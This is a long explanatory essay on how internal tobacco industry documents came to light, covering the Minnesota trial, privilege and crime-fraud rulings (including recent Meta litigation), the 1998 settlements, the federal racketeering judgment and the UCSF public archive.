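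In a speech titled *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, Walburn (1999) described how the lawyers used the documents. When a company witness testified that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer, they showed the jury a 1958 report by three British scientists, at least one from BAT, who had toured the American tobacco companies. The scientists reported that, with one exception, the people they met "believed that smoking causes lung cancer". The report summarized conversations, and the scientists still had doubts about how large a share of lung cancer deaths smoking caused. But it showed that the belief was common across competing companies six years before the surgeon general, the government's chief public health official, reached the same conclusion about men.

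Other witnesses denied that nicotine was a drug. The lawyers answered with a 1969 memo by William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist nicknamed "the Nicotine Kid". Dunn asked whether the company wanted to promote cigarette smoke as a drug. "It is, of course," he wrote, but warned of "dangerous FDA implications" if the idea got out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, so the memo showed a motive for the public denials.

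A 1973 Reynolds study was evidence against the companies' denial that they manipulated nicotine. Reynolds had taken apart Marlboro, a Philip Morris brand, to find out why it was selling so well. Its researchers concluded that Philip Morris had raised the pH of the smoke, making it less acidic, so that more of the nicotine was in a "free" form that the body absorbs faster. Reynolds then began work on a copy. Reynolds was only inferring what Philip Morris had intended, but the study was good evidence of what Reynolds itself meant to do.

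On April 14 the jury saw a 1969 memo from Reynolds's research director, Murray Senkus, to the company's legal department. Senkus wrote that if the defense of lawsuits required it, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files." The Associated Press reported that nobody presented evidence that day that Reynolds had removed any. Scott Appleton, a scientist who had worked at Reynolds in the 1980s, testified that he knew of no policy of destroying documents.

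David Bernick, a defense lawyer, told reporters that the state was taking documents out of context and that the files had plainly survived, since everyone was reading them in court. His point about survival was fair for the Senkus memo. His complaint about context was weaker. The companies had already made it to the special master reviewing their privileged papers, who noted that they had offered nothing from their own files to show that the state's selection was unrepresentative. They also could not easily dismiss the documents as the work of junior staff, because Senkus ran research at Reynolds and Dunn was a leading nicotine scientist. The age of the papers helped the state, which argued that the deception had started in the 1950s.

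Bernick's better defense was to ask whether anything in the documents would have made "a real-world difference" to smokers. If people would have smoked just as much after hearing the truth, the deception had not caused the state's medical bills, even if every memo was genuine.

### Why the case ended without a verdict

The defense finished its closing arguments on Thursday, May 7. Ciresi was to speak on Friday morning, and then the jury would begin to deliberate. Settlement talks had broken down several times over the previous three weeks, but negotiators for the two sides worked through the night, and Fitzpatrick announced a settlement on Friday afternoon.

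Industry analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the companies feared an enormous award of punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation to punish a defendant. The plaintiffs were asking for $1.77 billion in compensation, and the companies agreed to pay $6.6 billion, so they evidently thought a verdict could cost them far more. Reynolds blamed the judge, whose rulings had "placed a loaded gun to our head". In March the defense had asked him to withdraw from the case or declare a mistrial. Philip Morris's lead trial lawyer, by contrast, told Minnesota Public Radio (1998) he had a very good chance of winning.

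The plaintiffs also had reasons to settle. Walburn thought the companies could have kept a verdict on appeal for years. A jury could award money, but the settlement also opened the depositories to the public and restricted how the companies could market cigarettes. Several jurors were frustrated, and one said, "We didn't get closure."

By then the documents had already affected events outside the courtroom. Stawicki (1998) reported in *Tobacco trial* that two of Minnesota's largest health plans decided in March to sue the industry, saying that evidence from the trial had persuaded them. A proposed national settlement, which the companies and many states had favored in 1997, also lost momentum in Congress. Collins (1998) argued in *Tobacco* that critics of the deal had little to use against it until the Minnesota trial began. The timing is consistent with this, though the deal had other opponents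 and other problems.

Without the settlement, the protective order would have continued to cover most of the 33 million pages. The public would have had only the trial exhibits, the documents attached to motions, and whatever Congress or another court released.

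## How the court broke the tobacco lawyers' privilege

The companies filled two depositories with documents for Minnesota's lawyers, but they withheld more than 230,000 others as privileged. For these, Minnesota's lawyers could see only the privilege logs, in which each company had to list every document's date, author, recipients and subject, and the reason for withholding it. Reynolds described more than 6,800 of its documents with phrases like "scientific research" and "smoking and health issues". Ciresi and colleagues still worked out from the logs that more than 19,000 of the documents Reynolds withheld, about 40% of its privilege claims, concerned research into smoking and health. Because lawyers don't usually write laboratory reports, the plaintiffs suspected that the companies had used their legal departments to hide scientific research.

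### What privilege protects and how a client loses it

Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients will be frank with their lawyers and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. It covers a communication only if the client is seeking legal advice, in confidence, from a lawyer acting as a lawyer. The party that claims the privilege has to prove this. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so if a chemist writes to a company lawyer for advice about a test result, the company can withhold the letter but not the result. A lawyer who manages a research program or edits a press release is doing business work, and the privilege doesn't cover messages about it.

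A separate protection, called work product, covers material that a party prepares mainly because of a lawsuit. Tobacco companies had been in court for so long that they claimed it for almost everything. *A Survey Of Recent Developments In The Law* (Young, 1999) describes a Kansas case in which Reynolds argued that it had commissioned a whole class of research for litigation. The court replied that Reynolds was "in the business of litigation" and had to connect each document to a particular suit.

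A client can also lose a valid privilege. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court said that a client who consults a lawyer for help in committing a fraud "will have no help from the law". This crime-fraud exception applies only to wrongdoing that the client is committing or planning, so someone who asks a lawyer how to answer for a past fraud keeps the privilege. In the *Discovery Order* from a copyright suit against Meta, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to apply the exception because the plaintiffs had not shown that the alleged crime was still planned or under way.

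A challenger who invokes the crime-fraud exception has to show, without having read the lawyers' messages, that they helped a fraud, so courts proceed in steps. The challenger first offers enough other evidence to give a reasonable person a good-faith belief that the documents may reveal a crime or fraud. The judge may then read them privately. Next, the challenger must make a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would support a finding of fraud if unrebutted, and the company gets a chance to respond. Finally, the judge has to connect the communications to the fraud. Minnesota requires that a communication furthered the fraud and was closely related to it.

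Courts disagree about how much proof of fraud to demand before lifting the privilege. Most accept a prima facie case or probable cause, some require proof that fraud is more likely than not, and a minority require proof of every element of a fraud claim. Under any standard, the ruling decides only who may see the documents, so the plaintiff still has to prove the fraud at trial.

### *Haines v. Liggett*

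Judge Sarokin of the federal court in New Jersey was the first to look closely at the tobacco industry's privilege claims. In *Haines v. Liggett* he privately read papers about research the companies had sponsored through the Council for Tobacco Research, which they founded with the "Frank Statement" of 1954. He concluded in 1992 that the research was not independent. He wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation", and that the companies had filed potentially adverse results under "special projects" and deliberately used privilege to keep them secret.

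An appeals court reversed him that year, ruling that he had violated the law that governs how district judges work with magistrates, who handle many pretrial disputes. It also gave the case to another judge because of his remarks about the industry, and held that a company must be able to defend its privilege with evidence and argument before a judge takes it away. The plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw in 1993, before the privilege claims were resolved. Later judges took care to let the tobacco companies defend their privilege in this way, which made a second reversal less likely.

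### The theory of fraud

Minnesota's lawyers first argued, in 1996, that the companies had forfeited their privilege by writing useless privilege logs. Judge Fitzpatrick rejected the argument that November but warned the companies to describe their documents properly, and they didn't. When Liggett broke with the other companies in March 1997, they claimed a joint privilege over about 2,400 of its papers, so the judge had to rule on the crime-fraud exception.

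The plaintiffs argued that the fraud had begun with the "Frank Statement" and was still going on. The companies had promised smokers independent research and honest reporting. In 1972 a Philip Morris vice president said, "If our product is harmful, we'll stop making it," but in 1970 a senior scientist at the company had written privately that the industry was interested in evidence denying that smoking causes disease. The plaintiffs said lawyers had furthered the fraud by choosing the research and keeping unfavorable results in their files.

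Special projects were the clearest example. Scientists on the council's advisory board approved its ordinary grants, but industry lawyers picked the special projects without the public knowing. The council's own special projects were meant to produce helpful findings for publication. "Lawyers' special projects" were not for publication, and Ciresi and colleagues describe them as research that might incriminate smoking. According to one of Liggett's papers, a proposal became a council project if the council's scientific director liked it and a lawyers' project if he didn't. This is weaker evidence than the plaintiffs claimed, because he could have disliked a proposal simply for being bad science.

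The companies' own executives gave better evidence. In 1978 the chief executive's office at the cigarette maker Lorillard complained that the industry had "abdicated" the direction of its research to the lawyers. The chairman of the council's scientific board wrote that the council should be renamed the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

Any party to a lawsuit may hire experts and keep quiet about those whose findings don't help it, so the plaintiffs' case for fraud depended on the tobacco companies' public promises to publish whatever they found. A company that has promised this to its customers can't honestly use its lawyers to keep unwelcome findings secret.

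Fewer than 10% of the withheld documents directly concerned the council or its special projects, so the plaintiffs needed a broader argument. They said that a manufacturer has a duty to study its product's dangers and warn customers, whether or not anyone sues. Fitzpatrick agreed in an order on May 9, 1997, and found a prima facie case of fraud. He objected that the companies advertised research that suited them while claiming privilege for research "which may lead to the opposite conclusion".

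### Sorting 230,000 documents

In March 1997 Fitzpatrick had appointed Mark Gehan as special master to examine the disputed documents and recommend rulings. The judge calculated that at five minutes a document Gehan would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. The companies proposed that he start with about twenty documents, and Brown & Williamson's lawyer told the judge "we'll see" about the rest.

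Fitzpatrick chose to rule on whole categories of documents. The companies declined to suggest any categories, so he adopted the plaintiffs' list, which included scientific research, special projects, public statements, children, and document destruction. The list had fourteen categories, counting subdivisions, and the companies had to sort their documents into them.

Gehan reviewed the Liggett papers first. At a three-day hearing in July, the companies could call any witness and argue some points without the plaintiffs' lawyers present. They called one witness, who discussed two documents. Gehan asked whether fraud was more likely than not, a stricter test than Minnesota law required, and found that it was. He made an exception for grants that the council's scientific board had approved. He recommended releasing 834 documents. Judge Fitzpatrick agreed in December, and wondered whether the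 companies had claimed privilege over ordinary papers to build a "haystack" in which to hide their "needles".

For the other companies' documents, Gehan drew a random sample from each category and told the companies which documents he would read. They promptly withdrew their privilege claims over many of them. He kept those documents in the sample because removing them could have undermined "the integrity of the entire procedure". The plaintiffs chose about 400 more for him to read. At four days of hearings in October, the companies called no witnesses but submitted fifty boxes of supporting material.

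One dispute concerned more than 2,500 reports by Frank Colby, a Reynolds scientist. Reynolds said he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. A plaintiffs' lawyer asked Colby whether he had really done his analysis for the whole company. Colby answered under oath that it "was channeled through the lawyers mostly".

On February 10, 1998, three weeks into the trial, Gehan issued a 144-page report recommending the release of about 39,000 documents from four categories: research, special projects, public statements, and documents that other courts had released or the plaintiffs had picked. He reasoned that much of the science had never been legal advice, and that the plaintiffs had a substantial need for any research that did count as work product because the companies were still denying in court that smoking causes disease. Where the privilege did apply, he concluded that the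 fraud exception removed it. He did not recommend releasing the other ten categories, which held most of the withheld documents.

Fitzpatrick adopted the report on March 7 and added a punishment because, he found, the companies had repeatedly claimed privilege where none existed, and abuse over "even one document taints the category". The state's appeals court turned the companies down on March 17, and its supreme court did the same on March 27. On April 2, Justice Thomas of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to halt the release. The companies then asked Justice Scalia, who referred the request to the full Court, which refused it on the morning of April 6. The plaintiffs had the documents by the next day, a month before the case settled.

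Some of the documents were plainly scientific. Reynolds's log described a 1955 report by Alan Rodgman, one of its scientists, as confidential information to help its lawyers give legal advice. The report was titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", and its title page didn't mention lawyers. Ciresi and colleagues concede that Rodgman's reports look fairly innocuous now, but think publishing them in the 1950s would have had dramatic consequences. That is hard to know, because smokers could already read alarming studies by outside scientists, but an admission from inside a cigarette company would have been harder to dismiss.

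Better evidence for the fraud theory came from a memorandum by Jones Day, Reynolds's outside law firm, about the company's research. Claude Teague told the firm's lawyers that the legal department had advised against circulating his 1953 survey of cancer research. He believed that the general counsel, Henry Ramm, had advised the company to collect and destroy the copies. In the mid-1960s a Reynolds scientist who was looking for nitrosamines, which cause cancer, in cigarette smoke was told to leave his results in his notebooks and not write a final report. The memorandum also recorded that when Willard Bright, another Reynolds scientist, was introduced as the company's senior scientist, he joked that Ramm was.

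### The case against the ruling

The companies objected that nobody had read most of the 39,000 documents. Fitzpatrick accepted that a tainted category might contain privileged material, so he almost certainly released some documents the companies had a right to keep. A random sample can show how often a company abuses its privilege, but it can't identify the honest claims among the unread documents. The Minnesota Supreme Court never ruled on whether the procedure was proper, but it called a line-by-line review "an impossibility".

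The companies had made the problem worse by writing vague logs, and they could have brought Gehan any document they thought deserved separate treatment. Other courts have also declined to require a full reading. In 1998, for instance, a federal appeals judge rejected Honda's argument that a trial judge had to inspect every document before ordering its release.

Florida's special master, whose review opened eight documents after the Williams leak, had worked on a much smaller scale. The state picked twenty documents, and the companies dropped their claims over seven. The special master read the rest and heard the companies' rebuttal. An appeals court approved the procedure in 1997, holding that once the state had made its prima facie case, the companies had to show that their explanation was more likely true than not. The companies got a decision on each disputed document, but the method would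 have been far too slow for 230,000.

Courts in Kansas and Washington State individually examined nearly the same set of some thirty Reynolds documents. The Kansas court found evidence of the fraud in only two, according to Young, and the Washington court had to rely on the fraud exception for just one. The exception therefore reached much further in Minnesota, where Gehan applied it to categories of documents. But the closer reading helped Reynolds little, because most of the documents weren't privileged. The Washington court ordered the company to produce 27 in full and six with deletions. Gehan's simplest reason for disclosure, that research is not legal advice, would probably have been enough to release many of Minnesota's 39,000 documents without any finding of fraud.

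Imwinkelried and McCall (1999), in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, thought that Gehan had reached the right result by dangerous reasoning. They doubted that the Minnesota precedent he relied on let him find fraud without all its legal elements, though they thought the industry's conduct met even the full definition. They worried more about the simple ground, which turned on whether the research's main purpose was legal. Companies always have a business reason to study whether their products are safe, so a court that applies this test will almost never protect such research. A company that expects to hand its findings to plaintiffs may decide not to look for dangers.

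They proposed a separate privilege for a company's candid study of its own failings. The company would lose it by putting the research "in issue", for example by publishing only the favorable part and misleading the public. Under that rule the tobacco files would still have come out, because of the industry's promises. But a company that said nothing about its research could keep all of it secret. The tobacco case also gives little support to the idea that secrecy encourages research. The manufacturers believed for decades that privilege protected their files, yet Gehan found that they had probably agreed among themselves to avoid research on smoking and health.

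### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

Plaintiffs still use the crime-fraud exception, and authors suing OpenAI have invoked it over the company's deletion of pirated books, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The closest recent parallel to tobacco is the suit that the District of Columbia filed in 2023 against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under its consumer protection law over harm to teenage users. Meta produced four documents in which its researchers discussed lawyers' advice, then demanded them back as privileged.

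Judge Yvonne Williams read all four and ruled for the District on October 23, 2025. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, two concerned advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation about harmful content that researchers had planned to give executives. All four dated from after October 2022, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits in federal court.

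The District had also argued that Meta gave up its privilege when a senior executive denied in a 2021 interview that the company buried research it disliked. Williams rejected this because Meta had neither revealed legal advice nor made the statement to gain an advantage in court. Under Imwinkelried and McCall's proposal, she might have decided differently. She relied instead on the crime-fraud exception, which in the District of Columbia extends to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in the federal lawsuits, but said she was not deciding whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

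Two California judges considered the same documents in January 2026 and left the privilege in place. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice, two business groups, filed in support of Meta, summarizes their reasons. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may privately advise a client on the direction of its future research and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

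The business groups argue that Williams's reasoning would expose ordinary legal advice, since lawyers always try to make their clients harder to sue. They have a point about her broad wording. She also ruled without a hearing on whether Meta had destroyed anything, and when she refused to reconsider in January she declined to look at the employees' statements. But the California judges' test works badly when lawyers stop research before it starts, because there is no earlier version to preserve. Minnesota's lawyers dealt with this by arguing that the fraud was in what the companies had promised the public, and they needed decades of advertisements and internal memos to prove it.

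On July 16, 2026, the District's highest court refused to overturn Williams's order, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Meta had to show a clear and indisputable error because it had asked the court to step in before the end of the case. As in Minnesota, the refusal let the order stand without settling whether its reasoning was right.

The federal court in California has continued to reject the fraud argument while pressing Meta on its privilege claims in other ways. The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported that by early June the court had ordered the company to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck. In September the court told Meta to recheck its privilege claims over 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that the plaintiffs had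 complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and that their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use in privilege logs. Law360 also reported in September, as Meta was settling with 29 states, that lawyers for individual plaintiffs had asked the court to appoint a special master.

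## What the 1998 settlements traded and what they published

In June 1997 the cigarette makers and a group of state attorneys general announced a plan to settle all the state suits at once for $368.5 billion over 25 years. The companies would also accept FDA regulation and limits on marketing. In return they wanted protection from smokers' suits as well as the states'. The plan would have banned class actions, in which one suit covers a large group of people, and punitive damages for past conduct. It would also have capped the damages the companies paid each year. States can't sign away the rights of individual smokers, so the plan needed an act of Congress.

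Senator John McCain's bill, the main attempt to turn the proposed settlement into law, raised the cost to about $516 billion and would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack. The industry withdrew its support in April 1998 and ran advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase. In May the Senate voted to remove the cap on damages, one of the plan's main attractions for the companies. On June 17 only 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than needed, and the bill died.

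Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* recounts that the companies put documents online when members of Congress demanded to see them. Thomas Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, subpoenaed documents that the companies had called privileged, and the committee's website soon held about 40,000, according to Weigum and Ravnitzky.

After the bill failed, the states could bargain only with their own claims. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for about $36 billion in total. The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement on November 23, 1998, and expected $206 billion through 2025, according to Lester and Cork's *A Complex Achievement*.

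### Payments that follow cigarette sales

Minnesota's *Settlement Agreement and Stipulation for Entry of Consent Judgment*, signed on May 8, required the companies to pay the state $1.31 billion in six installments by January 2003, plus 2.55% of a preset national sum every year, forever. That sum rose from $4 billion in 1998 to $8 billion in 2003, bringing the yearly payment to $204 million before adjustments. The Los Angeles Times put the state's total at $6.17 billion over 25 years, with another $469 million for Blue Cross. The companies paid the plaintiffs' lawyers separately, and Ciresi's firm accepted 7.1% instead of the 25% in its contract.

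Each yearly payment rises by at least 3% for inflation and falls when cigarette sales fall. The formula multiplies the payment by the ratio of that year's sales to sales in 1997, then divides the result by 0.98. If sales are 20% below their 1997 level, Minnesota loses about 18% of the payment, though it gets a little back if the companies' profits have grown.

The other states made a similar deal for more money. Under the *Master Settlement Agreement*, the four largest companies owed $12.7 billion in initial payments by 2003, plus yearly payments that rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018 and also have no end date. After the first payment, each company's share depends on how many cigarettes it shipped the year before, not on what it hid from smokers in the 1960s.

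The payments therefore work much like a sales tax. Each additional pack a manufacturer sells adds to what it owes, and its main rivals face the same cost, so they could all raise prices without losing many customers to one another. On the day the states signed, the largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack.

The arrangement also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. In 1999 Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, told legislators that the payments would drop to zero if Americans stopped smoking, according to a North Dakota Legislature record. Philip Morris's controller had told her during the negotiations that the industry expected to lose 30% of its American market in ten years.

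Cigarette sales fell. Lester and Cork report that the states had received $138.8 billion by April 2020. The contract's base schedule, before any adjustment for inflation or sales, called for about $165 billion by then. The cuts for falling sales and market share had more than canceled two decades of inflation increases.

Some states increased their financial stake in cigarette sales by borrowing against the settlement money. In 2002 Washington State's Tobacco Settlement Authority offered about $518 million of bonds backed by settlement payments. States already had a conflict of interest because they taxed cigarettes, but now a sudden drop in smoking would hurt bondholders as well as the state budget.

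Manufacturers that had not signed the agreement owed nothing, so they could undercut those that had. The agreement therefore put some of the states' money at risk. If the signers' combined market share fell more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and economists found that the agreement was a significant cause, the states would lose 3% of their payments for each further point, with a different rate for very large losses. A state could avoid the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that made non-signers pay a comparable amount into escrow. The money stays there for 25 years to cover any judgment the state wins against the company, and then the company gets back whatever is left. Every state in the agreement passed such a law.

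These laws had a public health purpose, because cheap cigarettes from companies that had not signed would have undone part of the price increase. Still, states that had accused the big companies of conspiring against competition were now protecting them from cheaper competitors.

### What the companies agreed to stop

Both settlements ended tobacco billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, and cigarette-branded hats and T-shirts. The Master Settlement Agreement also banned cartoons such as Reynolds's Joe Camel and generally limited each company to one brand-name sponsorship a year. A law imposing the same limits could have failed in court, because the Constitution partly protects advertising as free speech, but the companies waived their constitutional objections when they signed.

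The tobacco companies kept many ways to advertise. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids pointed out that the companies could still use magazines, direct mail, shop displays and the Marlboro cowboy. Shops could still put up outdoor cigarette signs of up to 14 square feet, even near schools.

The industry also had to close the Tobacco Institute, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Council for Tobacco Research, whose special projects had been central to Minnesota's case for fraud. The companies are barred from recreating the council. They may form new trade associations, but each must have independent lawyers and keep minutes of its board meetings. The companies also promised not to conspire to suppress research, as Minnesota had accused them of doing. They did not promise to do any research, and they can still claim privilege over any research they do.

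The companies also paid for a national foundation to discourage young people from smoking, including $1.45 billion over five years for public education. The foundation could not spend that money on any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. The industry was therefore funding advertisements about the dangers of smoking while limiting what the foundation could reveal in them about the companies' conduct. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cigarette companies used this clause to try to stop several of the advertisements, apparently because they thought they still had a reputation to protect.

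### The documents and the release of claims

Minnesota's settlement opened both depositories to the public for ten years. The companies also had to send the Minneapolis depository, within 30 days, any documents they disclosed in other American smoking lawsuits. The 211,000 documents still privileged stayed sealed, and the companies began withdrawing them, according to Weigum and Ravnitzky. In November 1998 the judge ordered the release of the detailed indexes the companies had made for their own lawyers, but the companies appealed.

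The Master Settlement Agreement made many of the documents easier to get. The four companies had to keep their documents on websites until June 30, 2010, and add anything they produced in later smoking suits within 45 days. They could leave out anything they still claimed was privileged, a trade secret or confidential business information. The states got no new procedure for challenging those claims, and could ask for disclosure only where a judge or special master had already rejected a claim of privilege or trade secrecy.

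In exchange, the states gave a release of claims, promising not to sue again over the companies' past conduct in making, selling, researching and promoting tobacco, including wrongdoing the states did not yet know about. This was a real concession because researchers were about to start reading millions of pages, and a state that found a new fraud from the 1970s in them could no longer sue over it. For conduct after the settlement, the states gave up only claims for money arising from the use of tobacco, such as medical costs, so they can still sue to stop new deception.

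The release also covered claims by cities and counties. If one of them sued anyway and won, the company could subtract the judgment from what it owed the state. Smokers kept the right to sue, alone or in class actions, and prosecutors could still bring criminal charges.

### The federal racketeering judgment

The federal government had signed neither settlement. In 1999 it sued the companies to recover its own medical costs. The suit also included claims under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organized crime that allows civil suits over a pattern of fraud. Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed the medical-cost claims in 2000 but let the racketeering claims proceed, according to a Justice Department history of the case.

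After a nine-month trial without a jury, Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the diseases that smoking and secondhand smoke cause, about addiction and their control of nicotine levels, and about the benefits of "low tar" brands. She found Liggett not liable. Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge's opinion in the government's RICO litigation* counts more than 4,000 findings of fact in the opinion. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) notes that documents from the state suits informed the ruling. The companies had denied any wrongdoing in both 1998 settlements, but Kessler found that they had committed fraud, a question Minnesota's jury never got to decide.

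Kessler could do little about past violations, because an appeals court had held that RICO lets a judge in a civil case only prevent and restrain future ones. The government had also cut the penalty it sought from $130 billion to $10 billion, over the objection of its own expert witness, according to JURIST's *Judge rules tobacco industry liable in racketeering lawsuit* (2006). Kessler did not order the companies to fund the quit-smoking program the government had wanted.

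The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* permanently barred the tobacco companies from misleading the public about cigarettes and from using words such as "light" and "mild" to suggest a brand was safer. They also had to publish corrective statements on five subjects, from disease to nicotine manipulation, in newspapers, on television, on their websites and with cigarette packs. Judge Kessler wanted the television advertisements to start by February 2007, but the companies appealed for eleven years and the first statements ran in November 2017. By then an appeals court had removed a line saying that the companies had deliberately deceived the public. Signs went up in shops only in 2023, for two years. Readers learned more from the statements about smoking than about the industry's lies, and by 2017 most already knew that smoking was deadly.

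The companies' duty to publish their documents nearly lapsed during the appeals. The Minnesota settlement's requirement ended in 2008 and the Master Settlement Agreement's in 2010, while Kessler's order was on hold. The companies agreed to keep publishing until the appeals were over, according to *Transparency as a remedy against racketeering* (Muggli, Crystal and Klausner, 2014). Kessler's order had run only to 2016. In 2011 she extended it to September 1, 2021, to give the public the fifteen years she had intended, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris* (2011). She also ruled that year that British American Tobacco was outside her jurisdiction.

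In March 2011 the companies asked to close the Minneapolis depository. They argued that it cost them $1 million a year, that few people used it and that their websites held nearly everything. Staff at the UCSF library compared the indexes and found more than 100,000 documents in the depository that were missing from the websites. The companies then withdrew the request. They had also moved more than 3,000 documents from the public shelves to a locked room. The government and health groups challenged this, and by 2014 the companies had returned over 2,300 of them. Without the depository, nobody outside the companies could easily have checked whether the websites were complete.

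The later disclosures were also less complete. Muggli and colleagues counted 328,000 documents dated 2004 to 2013 that the companies had produced. The companies had withheld about 60% of them as privileged or confidential.

The duty to publish ended on September 1, 2021. The depository closed to the public and the companies no longer had to maintain their websites, though UCSF keeps copies of the files, according to Tasker's *Tobacco Document Depository Closes, but Access Remains Open at UCSF*. Tobacco companies must still hand over documents to people who sue them. But neither the settlements nor Kessler's order now requires them to publish those documents, so a protective order can keep new ones secret, as it could before 1998. The yearly payments, the marketing limits and Kessler's ban on deception have no end date.

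### Whether it was a good bargain

C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, called Minnesota's work on the documents "one of the most significant public health achievements" of the late twentieth century.

Critics of the Master Settlement Agreement say the companies bought immunity from their most dangerous opponents and passed the cost on to smokers, many of them addicted. Smokers did pay, through higher prices, though higher prices also lead some people to smoke less. Lester and Cork call the agreement a success by many measures but report that some public health advocates remain disappointed with its long-term effects. One reason for the disappointment is that the states could spend the money on anything.

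The 1998 settlements ended the lawsuits brought by the states, the plaintiffs best able to pay for another search of the companies' files. The companies did not get full immunity, since the settlements left out the 1997 plan's protections from smokers' class actions and punitive damages. Minnesota got a better deal than the other states because its lawyers had spent years reading the documents before it gave up its claims. Most of the other states gave up claims they had investigated less thoroughly, and the documents they got in return came largely from Minnesota's case.

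## The public archive of tobacco documents

UCSF's online collection of tobacco papers began with 1,381 Brown & Williamson documents from the 1994 leak (Glantz 2025, *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*). It now holds about 20 million (Glantz, *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*). The university library set up the collection, now called Truth Tobacco Industry Documents, in 2002 to give the public permanent access to the papers from the state lawsuits. The companies had to maintain their own document websites only temporarily.

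The American Legacy Foundation, which tobacco companies had to fund under the Master Settlement Agreement, gave UCSF $15 million for the archive and a new research center, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*. The archive is now part of UCSF's wider Industry Documents Library, which held more than 26 million documents in late 2025, according to its director, Tasker, in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*.

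By August 2026 people had produced more than 1,200 publications from these documents, including books, films, journalism and legal filings as well as scientific papers (UCSF, 2026). Tasker counts 20 academic articles that cited the library's files in 2025. Crosby, in *UCSF Industry Documents Library's New Website Improves User Experience*, reports about 110,000 visits in 2024 and more than 8 million since 2002, so traffic in 2024 was less than a third of the yearly average. The busiest years of research may be over, although a change in how the library counts visits could also explain the drop.

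### Copying and indexing the files

In 2002 the National Association of Attorneys General gave UCSF a large set of index records and page images. UCSF's library then collected new documents with web crawlers, programs that automatically visit websites and copy their contents, according to Wikipedia's article *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents*.

BAT's papers couldn't be collected by crawling because the company had no duty to put them on a website (MacKenzie, Collin and Lee, *The Tobacco Industry Documents*). BAT restricted access to the Guildford depository and refused to supply electronic copies, according to UCSF's *Millions of secret British tobacco industry documents to be released* (2004). The Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute, a charitable funder, gave UCSF about $1 million to put the papers online, and UCSF worked with researchers in London and at the Mayo Clinic. The first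 million pages appeared in October 2004, more than six years after the settlement that opened Guildford (Ravven, *Long-concealed British tobacco industry documents released online*, 2004).

Text recognition software makes the scanned pages searchable, though it often fails on handwriting and faint carbon copies. Index records list details such as each document's date, author and recipients. Lawyers stamped a serial number, called a Bates number, on every page before handing it over. Pages with neighboring numbers often came from the same file, so a researcher who finds a revealing memo can look at the papers that were next to it.

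The library rebuilt its website in 2025, mainly to handle its growing opioid collection. The open-source software it used cut costs and lets other libraries build similar archives. The staff include archivists, software developers and people who check the quality of the records. In 2023 the library also tested how accurately software could transcribe its audio and video recordings, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *September 2023 Updates* (2023).

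### From 15,000 documents to 416

In 2008 tobacco companies began lobbying the European Union to lift its ban on snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip. They argued that switching to it would reduce the harm to smokers. In *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe*, Peeters and Gilmore (2013) searched UCSF's archive, mostly for papers from BAT, and compared this argument with the companies' private reasons for their interest in snus.

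They started in May 2010 with obvious words such as "snus", "snuff" and "smokeless tobacco", and combined them with "Europe" and "EEC", the old abbreviation for the European Economic Community. The first useful documents contained the names BAT's staff had used, such as "Penzance", the code name for a study of whether Europeans would accept smokeless tobacco. Peeters and Gilmore then searched for the code names, for BAT's New Products Committee and for the people involved, and read documents with neighboring Bates numbers. Researchers call this snowball searching, because each round supplies search terms for the next.

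The searches returned more than 15,000 documents, which Peeters and Gilmore narrowed to about 416, dated from 1971 to 2009. When a search returns too many results, researchers commonly read only the first 50 to 350 and discard duplicates and irrelevant documents, according to *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants*. Most projects narrow their results similarly. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites*, a study of how BAT courted policymakers, used 185 search terms to retrieve 9,603 documents and examined 764 in detail.

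Peeters and Gilmore stopped when new searches kept returning documents they had already seen. This rule is sensible, but it shows only that they had exhausted their search terms. They could have missed a whole project if BAT had used a code name they never came across.

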